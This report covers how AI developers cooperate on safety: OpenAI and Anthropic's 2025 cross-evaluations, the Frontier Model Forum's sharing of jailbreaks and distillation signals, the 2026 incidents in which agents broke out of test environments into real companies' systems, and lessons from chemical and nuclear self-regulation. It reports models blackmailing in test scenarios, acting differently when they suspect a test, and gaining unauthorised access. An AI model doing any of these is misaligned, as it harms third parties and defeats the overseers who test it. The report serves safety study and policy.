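| People had found the instruction-conflict prompts by attacking OpenAI's models | OpenAI | OpenAI's |
| The scheming scenarios targeted OpenAI's smaller reasoning models | OpenAI | OpenAI's |
| The jailbreak grader often marked subtle refusals as failures | OpenAI | Anthropic's |
| The blackmail scenarios reflected Claude's known faults | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
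| The format for using tools suited Claude | Anthropic | OpenAI's |
| The software did not keep a model's hidden reasoning between turns | Anthropic | OpenAI's, especially o3 and o4-mini |

The tool format led GPT-4o and o3 to make clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all conversations. Most often, they said they would use a tool and then stopped. Bowman and colleagues think these errors complicate the results on deception and self-preservation but don't much affect those on misuse and sycophancy.

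Treating both sides equally can also distort the results. OpenAI's models accept a separate message from the product's developer. Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI left it out of the main comparison. With that message included, o3 scored above 0.98 on the maths tutor test and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Leaving it out made the comparison fairer but less realistic, because a customer could use the feature.

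Some models also wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and they may have behaved differently because of it. The exercise is therefore better evidence that a model can behave in a certain way than of how often it does. A developer looking for faults to fix may only need to know that a behavior can occur, but a customer choosing between two products also needs to know how often.

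It is less clear how many faults each company found that the other had missed in its own models. OpenAI said that most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified matched its existing research priorities. It found Anthropic's tests more novel on subjects it had paid less attention to, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic said that it had learned about its models' limits from OpenAI's results and had improved its own tools by testing OpenAI's models. Neither company described a serious danger that it would otherwise have overlooked.

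### What made it possible and what it left out

The companies gave up few secrets. Any customer could already send requests to these models, so the main concessions were the relaxed filters and the researchers' time. Each company also received about as much as it gave, and neither could publish the other's faults without having its own published. Because only two companies were involved, they could agree on terms and publish within one summer.

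The two developers had slightly different access to each other's models. OpenAI read and published passages of Opus 4's reasoning, while Anthropic could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. The exercise still went ahead, but a larger group would have had to resolve more such differences.

OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues write that coordinating directly with another developer takes substantial logistical work. They expect such coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing and think that publishing tests, as Anthropic has done with several of its own, is easier to scale. Any developer can use published tests without an agreement, but could also train a model to pass them.

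The exercise had no independent judge to settle disagreements. Each company chose which tests to run, graded the answers and picked the examples to publish. The companies may also have had a reason to go easy on each other, since each was about to publish a report on the other, but the reports show little sign of this. Anthropic rated o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as its own models or better, but it also reported that GPT-4.1 had explained how to weaponise anthrax. OpenAI reported Claude's high refusal rates as well as the areas where Claude did better. Readers still cannot know whether either company left anything out.

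Neither report described a duty to act on the findings. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on misuse, sycophancy and hallucination, and Anthropic said Opus 4.1 had made significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. These were the companies' assessments of their own models, which a second round of testing could have checked.

Testing only public models made the exercise less risky, but it also limited how much harm the exercise could prevent. A developer that learns of a fault after release can still repair it, but people may already have used the faulty model, whereas a developer that learns of it earlier can delay the release.

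### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the results were published, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken these terms by using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the launch of GPT-5.

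The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, reports that OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding and creative writing, as well as on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, both to measure progress and to improve safety.

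Safety testing can be hard to separate from competitive research because the same requests can serve both. If OpenAI asks Claude a hundred questions about self-harm, it learns how safely Claude answers them and how well GPT-5 would have to do to outperform Claude. Anthropic can see the requests but not what OpenAI does with the answers.

Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse reports that this exception covered OpenAI, while The Decoder reports that Anthropic didn't clarify whether it did. In June, the month the joint tests began, Anthropic had already withdrawn most of its access from Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

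OpenAI called the August decision disappointing but did not restrict Anthropic's access in return. Less than four weeks later, the companies published their safety findings side by side, a combination that Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* called intriguing. A serious commercial dispute did not end their cooperation on safety, but this was a fairly easy test because Anthropic had finished its testing by early July and publication required no further access. If the dispute had broken out in June, Anthropic would have had to decide whether to let a company it accused of breaking its terms keep using Claude. A separate contract for safety testing could settle that question in advance.

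### Plans for a binding agreement

The companies later tried to write such a contract. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on talks from earlier that year. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean account of the report, says lawyers for both sides worked on a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden risks in each other's models. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and agreed not to keep the other's data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the deal excluded unreleased models.

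It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic ever finalised the agreement. A person familiar with the talks could not say whether they had done so before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as still under way. Ehsan (2026), however, wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but he relied on another outlet's summary of the reporting.

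As of October 2026, neither company had announced a signed agreement or a second round of tests. Neither had published a joint evaluation with Google DeepMind, although OpenAI had worked with it on safety. In November, Kumari found in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that build the models.

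The proposed contract would have given the companies enforceable terms, which the 2025 exercise lacked, but not deeper access. Felstead holds that direct relations can support both binding commitments and deep collaboration, and the contract fits only the claim about binding commitments.

The promise not to keep data is meant to guard against distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. A safety tester receives thousands of answers that could be useful for such training. Deleting them would reduce the risk but make it harder to defend a finding that the other company disputes.

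Ehsan sees legal liability as another obstacle. If a rival warns a developer about a fault and the developer releases the model anyway, a court may treat the warning as proof that the developer knew of the risk. Elon Musk, who proposed in September 2026 that labs review each other's models before release, said the liability in that case would be enormous. Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing is unstable, because a company can avoid creating this evidence against itself by not taking part.

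Ehsan's argument underrates what the company gains. A warning gives it the chance to fix the fault before anyone is hurt, and an accident could harm it far more than a delay. The threat of liability would also create the pressure to act on findings that was missing in 2025. The argument is stronger for a company that expects to release its models on schedule whatever a rival finds, because it has little reason to ask for the warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also worried that cooperation between leading developers could break competition law.

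### Testing by a neutral institute

A government institute with no competing product can also test developers' models. The main examples are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. An institute can test models from several companies without giving any of them access to the others' models. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary critical of cooperation between developers, says the US institute has done more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many of them before release.

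Early access is the institute's clearest advantage. Neither the 2025 exercise nor the contract under discussion in 2026 covered unreleased models. Testing those would show a rival how far ahead or behind it was, and in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge often leads competitors to take more risks. An institute can learn about a dangerous capability without telling other developers how close a company is to releasing it.

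An institute also saves work because it requires fewer agreements and fewer sets of tests. If six developers all tested each other, they would run 30 sets of tests, five each, while an institute would run six. It could use the same tests for every company, which would make the results easier to compare, though it would still have to adapt its software to each model.

Rivals have expertise that an institute may lack. Bowman and colleagues note that much of the research on testing whether models behave as intended takes place inside AI companies, which publish it late or not at all. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, they applied some of these in-house methods to new models and learned how to improve the methods. An institute that keeps its methods and findings confidential wouldn't spread that knowledge. However, according to AI Central, the developers share results of the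 US evaluations with one another, which would spread some of the knowledge while revealing less than direct access to the models would.

A developer can ignore a neutral institute's warning as easily as a rival's unless the law or a contract lets the institute delay a release. Even when a company gives private evaluators access much like an employee's, it still largely controls what they can see, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

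The two approaches could be combined. For example, Anthropic could give an institute one of its in-house tests, and the institute could run it on an unreleased OpenAI model and send the detailed results only to OpenAI. OpenAI would benefit from Anthropic's expertise before release without giving Anthropic access to the model. OpenAI has suggested that independent evaluators could help with shared testing software and standards. Anthropic would learn less from this arrangement than it did in 2025, when it could read the answers and improve its tests, so it might want OpenAI to contribute a test in return.

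## Sharing threats and incidents through an industry body

A developer can pass on a warning in an afternoon, while testing a rival's models takes a lot of preparation. One warning may also help several firms. The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel for such warnings. In 2026, rivals were copying its members' models, and several of the members' own safety tests went wrong. The channel might have helped with both problems.

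### How the agreement works

The Frontier Model Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, after all its members had signed. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out with the firms' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed. It had also tried the idea on a small scale by helping to notify researchers doing similar work at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers.

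The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats: attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorised access to it. A firm can share who the attackers might be, how they got in and what technical traces they left.
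- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting without human control.

The Forum intends this sharing to cover risks to national security and public safety, so a model that gives bad tax advice would be out of scope.

Only member firms can take part, and they can use what they receive only for a fixed list of purposes set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A firm that learns of a jailbreak from a rival can test its own models with it or generate training examples to fix the same weakness. The list doesn't cover using the jailbreak in a sales pitch against the rival, and the Forum has not said how it would detect or punish this.

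Sharing is voluntary, so a member can apparently read every warning and send none. Suppose a firm loses 2 units, in staff time and embarrassment, by sending a warning, and each of the other five firms gains 1. The group gains 3 overall, but the sender gets nothing in return unless the others later send it something useful. Restricting the channel to members gives firms a reason to join, but not to contribute. In a group of six, the others should at least notice a member that sends nothing.

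The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes sharing among firms from incident reporting, in which a firm formally notifies a government body of a specific event, usually because the law requires it. It told a workshop in May 2026 that it has no role in mandatory reporting. It advises against letting participation in a sharing channel trigger a duty to report, since firms would then share less. The concern is reasonable, but the separation also means regulators don't automatically learn what firms tell one another.

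Other developers don't receive the warnings either. In February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May, it was still working on this.

### What members have shared

The fullest account of the channel's first year is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026. It reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

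A collection of jailbreaks is useful because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models, as claiming to be a fellow tutor did in the 2025 joint tests. A company that receives the collection can test its next model against every jailbreak in it before release.

In May, the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not identify the improvements or the firms. It has not published how many warnings members sent, whether all six sent any, or how long a warning took to arrive. Meserole did not give this information in his June testimony to Congress either. People outside the Forum therefore cannot tell how many firms use the channel, or how often.

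Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a published jailbreak would help attackers until every developer had fixed it. But the Forum could publish totals without revealing any flaw. Meserole argues that channels like this should favour useful information over volume, so a raw count of messages might mislead. The number of warnings that led a firm to change a model or safeguard would be more informative.

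### Sharing signs of model copying

The best-documented use of the channel is against distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic also wrote that industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms, and that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities.

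On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three firms were sharing such information through the Forum. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* adds that OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic's February statement shows that the company was sharing indicators with other labs, but not that it used the Forum to do so.

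A common channel suits this problem because each developer may see only part of a campaign. Suppose each developer investigates only when it finds 50 linked accounts, and a copier opens 30 accounts with each of six developers. No developer would investigate alone, but together they would find 180 accounts. Anthropic describes a similar pattern within its own service, where a single request looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Banning accounts one by one doesn't help much. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that were banned.

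Copying also gave the firms an unusually strong reason to share information. The culprit is an outside company, so a firm can send a warning without admitting to an accident of its own. Each firm also gains when a rival stops a copier, because a cheap imitation of ChatGPT takes customers from Claude and Gemini too. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to an anonymous source in the Bloomberg story.

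This shared commercial interest may explain why three fierce competitors were willing to work together on this problem, and why one of them publicly confirmed the cooperation. It did not start the channel, since the agreement was already a year old and members had exchanged jailbreaks before.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* also makes a safety argument, warning that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole adds that if the copier releases the model openly, criminals can use it without any safeguards. Using fraudulent accounts to access a model also fits the agreement's definition of a threat.

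The agreement allows members to use shared information only for safety and security, but blocking a copier's account protects both the public and the firm's profits, so it is hard to tell which purpose a particular warning served. The April case shows that rivals will share information when doing so serves both safety and profit, but it provides little evidence about whether they would share a warning that hurt their sales.

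### Did competition law hold the firms back?

People familiar with the effort told Bloomberg that companies' sharing of information on distillation remained limited because they weren't sure what antitrust guidance allowed. Later that month, the White House issued a memo on distillation. According to Defense One (2026), the administration promised to give companies more information about large-scale distillation attempts and help them coordinate against these. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that, the day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill to authorise sanctions against those responsible.

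The memo doesn't seem to have removed the uncertainty. In June, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what firms could share under antitrust and export control law, and he wrote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

These accounts are consistent, but they come from people who would benefit from looser rules, and none describes a particular warning that lawyers stopped. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. Both could be true if firms are comfortable sharing a jailbreak or a suspicious network address but less comfortable with anything that looks like a joint decision about customers. Developers that swap the addresses behind a set of fake accounts can each still decide what to do, but if they agree to refuse service to a competitor, they are acting together against it.

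### The test incidents of 2026

Warning rivals about one's own accident is harder because it means admitting a mistake. Several developers had such accidents in the summer of 2026. Most involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers. Its tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a faulty set-up left a connection open.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the count had risen to four by September. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August, which Irregular called the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*).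 OpenAI also attributed one of its incidents to Irregular's set-up. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue.

Martin (2026) points out in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that two other cases from that summer were separate. In one, OpenAI's agents broke out of a different test environment to reach Hugging Face. In the other, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design but took unauthorised actions.

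| Made public in 2026 | Developer | Incident | Irregular's test? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face | No | Martin |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three cases, with a fourth added by September | Yes | Anthropic; Stan |
| 4 August | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions in a UK government test | No | Anthropic |
| 5 August | Meta | Break-in at another company | Yes | Pardesi and Dey |
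| By 7 August | OpenAI | Break-in at a website | Yes | Martin |
| September | Google | Break-ins at three companies | Yes | Constantin |

There appears to be no public record of one developer warning another about the fault in Irregular's tests. They may have done so privately, since all four are members of the Forum and its channel is confidential.

Even if Anthropic and Google did not warn each other, the consequences were probably small, because a warning from Anthropic could have reached Google only slightly before Irregular's. Irregular told the affected developers about the fault in late July, according to Constantin. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the company had fixed the fault before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July.

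The more serious delay came before anyone knew about the fault, when there was nothing to report through a sharing channel. Google's incidents happened in May, roughly two months before Irregular notified its customers. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching more than 141,000 past test runs, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. At least two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

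Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* reports that OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face directly prompted Anthropic's search. The announcement reached every developer at once, including those outside the Forum, and they could act on it even though the cause turned out to be different. But going public can also draw legal scrutiny. A group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the break-in. A developer that expects that kind of response may prefer to warn its rivals in private or say nothing.

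It's also unclear whether the Forum's agreement covers accidents like these. The fault was in the test environment, not in a model, so it doesn't fit the definition of a vulnerability well. Nobody was attacking the models, so the accidents weren't threats in the agreement's sense either. A model that breaks into a real company does show a capability of concern, but a developer could report that capability without mentioning the faulty connection, which other developers needed to know about. The Forum's brief recommends voluntary channels for reporting near misses and early signs of danger, so adding a fourth category for failures in testing would fit that advice.

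Irregular worked for all the developers involved, so it was better placed than any of them to see that the cases had one cause. But as a contractor, it also had obligations to its clients. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected other customers. It later said it had timed its own report to follow its customers' public comments. That report gave no total number of incidents, according to The Record.

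SC Media's commentary suggests that contracts should let a customer find out whether its tests were affected if a testing company later discovers a fault in its set-up. With such a clause, the warning would reach every customer without any developer having to admit a problem to a rival.

### When to use a hub and when to call

A hub is a central body that receives a warning and passes it to everyone who needs it. Its advantage is clearest when many firms face the same threat. A developer that finds a new jailbreak can send one message to the Forum instead of five separate messages to its rivals. The lawyers also had to agree on terms only once, which took about a year.

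A hub could also remove the sender's name, which would make it easier to admit a mistake. This might not work well with only six members, because everyone can guess who sent a warning about a jailbreak that exploits a feature only Claude has. Anonymity also prevents members from seeing who never contributes. The Forum's staff could keep a private count of each firm's reports and raise the matter with firms that send none. The Forum's descriptions of the channel don't mention removing names or keeping such a count.

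A direct call is better when an incident is urgent. If OpenAI discovered that its agents were inside Anthropic's network, its security team should call Anthropic's without waiting for a third party to classify the message. The Forum treats incident response as a separate activity, which the affected developer's own teams usually lead. Its brief notes that firms respond better when they already have procedures and relationships in place. The Forum can help them prepare, for example by making sure each member knows whom to call at the others.

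Direct contact also makes sense when a flaw affects only two firms, perhaps because both use the same supplier. The other four would have to read details that are of no use to them. Direct contact is the only option when the firm in danger isn't a member. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which was not in the Forum, so a message to the Forum's members would not have reached it.

Some information is too sensitive to send to every member. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a document, sending it to all five other members instead of just one raises the chance of a leak from 2% to about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). The extra protection may be worth that risk for an ordinary jailbreak, but probably not for a description of how a model helped to design a pathogen, unless all five have the same problem.

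A developer that warns rivals about a capability of concern in its model also reveals how advanced the model is. This may make rivals less careful, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. The developer could reduce this risk by sharing a test for the capability without disclosing how its own unreleased model scored.

### Lessons from sharing centres in cybersecurity

Companies in other industries have shared warnings about cyberattacks for years through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), each serving one sector, such as banking or energy. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for a centre for AI, partly to help developers deal with distillation. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than create new ones, because building on established relationships is faster. He presents the Forum's channel as a complement to the ISACs. He heads one of the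 existing channels, so he has an interest in favouring them, but a new centre would have to repeat much of the legal work the Forum has already done.

The comparison with banks is imperfect because a developer that reports a jailbreak may be telling its closest competitors about a defect in its main product, while a bank that reports a wave of fraudulent emails reveals little about the products it sells. Signs of model copying are more like the bank's warning, which may be another reason developers were willing to exchange them.

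Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) have the same problem with free-riding, but Meserole's testimony includes no figures on how much their members contribute. Membership numbers wouldn't show this, because a centre with hundreds of members may depend on a handful for most of its warnings. The existence of ISACs therefore shows that competitors can set up and maintain a sharing channel, but not that most of them will send anything through it.

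The Forum has borrowed another idea from cybersecurity, a common scale for how serious a flaw is. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft that the Forum released for comment until 21 December 2026. The draft covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and gives each one a score from 0 to 3 on four questions: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

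A shared scale would help a hub more than a pair of firms. Two security teams can discuss a flaw until they agree on how urgent it is, but six firms that receive dozens of warnings need a quick way to decide which to deal with first. The Forum advises against relying on the draft scale yet. Ratings will also go out of date, because the scale's first score compares a jailbreak with the tools that attackers already have. A jailbreak rated 2 in 2026 would deserve a 0 by 2028 if free software could do the same job by then. The Forum would therefore have to rate old jailbreaks again before members could compare them with new ones.

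## When industry bodies raise safety standards and when they do not

Following an industry body's safety rules is more demanding than using the Frontier Model Forum's sharing channel, because members may have to pay for extra tests or delay a product. US nuclear operators and chemical companies both set up programmes with such rules after serious accidents, but the results were very different.

### Four ways to fall short

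An industry body may set its rules at the level its least willing member accepts. Suppose six developers would accept 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days of outside testing before each release. If all six must agree, the rule is 5 days. If four votes are enough, it can be 15 days, but the two firms that wanted less may leave. To find out whether the least willing member determined a rule, a researcher could check how many members already met it before the body adopted it. Drafts that got weaker as more firms joined would also be evidence.

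An industry body may lack the power to punish members that break its rules, or may have that power and never use it. Evidence of either would be known breaches that went unpunished, and members that behave no better than similar firms outside the body.

Decisions can also take too long. How much delay is acceptable between the first warning and a response depends on how quickly the danger grows. A two-year delay may be tolerable for a factory that runs for forty years, but AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

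Finally, firms with poor safety records may join to improve their reputations. Customers and courts can't easily see how careful a firm is, so they may treat membership as a sign of care. Researchers can test for this by comparing members' safety records from before they joined with those of firms that stayed out. If the poor performers improve after joining, the body has still raised safety.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

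In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association for chemical companies, adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

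Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices, but members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress once a year. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

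King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database in which US factories report their emissions each year. Their data cover 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the factories. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit. They measured how clean each factory was by the gap between its actual and expected emissions.

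Firms with dirtier factories were more likely to be members, as were large firms, well-known firms and firms in dirtier lines of business. This fits the idea that poor performers join for the reputation, but the 1990 figures are weak evidence for it, because a company could have joined the association for its lobbying long before Responsible Care existed. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test, because they knew the programme came with membership. They too were dirtier than firms that stayed out, though the link was weaker.

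Members of Responsible Care did not clean up faster than non-members. Before the programme, the two groups had improved at about the same pace. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. But when King and Lenox compared each firm's progress relative to its industry with its own progress at other times, membership made no statistically clear difference. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members than that it slowed them down.

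King and Lenox also consider other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may have improved things the study didn't measure, such as preparation for accidents. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The programme may have contributed to this by drawing campaigners' attention to the companies outside it.

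A company that changed very little could still benefit from membership. After an accident, for example, it could argue in court that it had followed common industry practice. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) suggests that large chemical companies such as Dow and DuPont kept the programme going, despite members that contributed little, because they had so much to lose if the industry's reputation got worse.

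Lenox also summarises his and Jennifer Nash's comparison of four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting dirty firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox suspects that expulsion explains the difference. That is plausible, but four programmes are too few to rule out other causes, such as how closely customers in each industry watch their suppliers.

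Expulsion works only if a member has something to lose, such as the members-only benefits that hold a larger group together in the stable-group model. Lenox notes that heavier penalties such as fines may raise antitrust concerns, and that a firm can escape any penalty by resigning.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO sends teams to inspect and rate its members' plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that INPO inspected 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities at 66 sites, every 24 months. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) drew on well over 100 interviews and found that INPO had been a powerful force for change in an industry with appalling safety practices.

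One of INPO's hardest cases was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator.

INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5, their lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". The rating rose to 4 in October 1986. The regulator was worried too, and its top staff official wrote to the chief executive in June 1986. Its chairman met him privately that November.

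None of this solved the problem. On 31 March 1987, the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the control room more professional. They had told the company's managers first, without success. In interviews that the company later collected, witnesses described rubber-band fights, video games and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

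INPO gave its first warning 27 months before the shutdown. That is slow, but the regulator had known about serious problems for at least nine months and, unlike INPO, could close the plant. Neither organisation acted on its own inspections as decisively as the regulator acted on the engineers' reports.

After the shutdown, the company insisted that the trouble lay at the plant, not its head office. Pate disagreed, telling the board committee in August 1987 that improvements were unlikely to last without fundamental changes in senior management. The regulator's chairman, Lando Zech, also blamed sloppy management when he rebuked the company's executives in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). That month, INPO's inspectors put Peach Bottom back in the lowest category.

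In January 1988, Pate asked the company to send his letter to the regulator, the plant's co-owners and its insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. As a condition of cover, the insurer had already asked the company in 1984 to have INPO send it every inspection report. The insurer, which had money at stake, could therefore learn of a bad rating even if the company's managers ignored it.

Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. By April, the company had a new chief executive, who confirmed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) that the shutdown order had been necessary. In a letter that September, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) acknowledged that the company had also received the largest civil penalty ever for a utility licensee.

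Nobody can say how much INPO contributed to this, because the company was also under pressure from the regulator and had an idle plant. King and Lenox write that INPO twice chose to give its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. At Peach Bottom, though, the shutdown came before Pate's letter. INPO's inspectors identified the problem early, but the company did not act until an outside authority forced it to.

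King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, regulation limited economic competition in its industry, and the regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", could punish companies that took advantage of the arrangement.

### Broad commitments by AI developers

The AI industry's broadest commitments have mostly lacked such an authority. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies' actions against a rubric. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%.

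Unlike Responsible Care, the Forum therefore doesn't seem to have attracted the worst performers. But this doesn't mean membership made the six companies more careful. They are large developers with staff to carry out such commitments and publicise the results. Apple also signed a year after the first group, and a careful company that published little could get a low score.

Even OpenAI's 83% doesn't show that the commitments changed its behaviour, since the company may have planned much of the work anyway. The study also criticises the commitments' often vague wording and finds that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them.

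At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. But each company chose its own thresholds, much as chemical companies chose their own pollution targets, so a company could comply by choosing a threshold it never expected to reach.

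The White House accord of 29 September 2026 fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies and US officials took 65 days to add deadlines, including those for hiring an auditor and convening a board committee. Reuters reported that the companies also agreed to announce, by 31 December, a process for internal controls meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

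The companies could meet every deadline in the accord and still do very different amounts of work, which has so far been a bigger problem than slow decisions. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. One company's auditor might spend weeks trying to get a model to break out of its test environment, while another's might only check that the company has a written policy. The companies have promised to develop standards together, which could narrow the gap.

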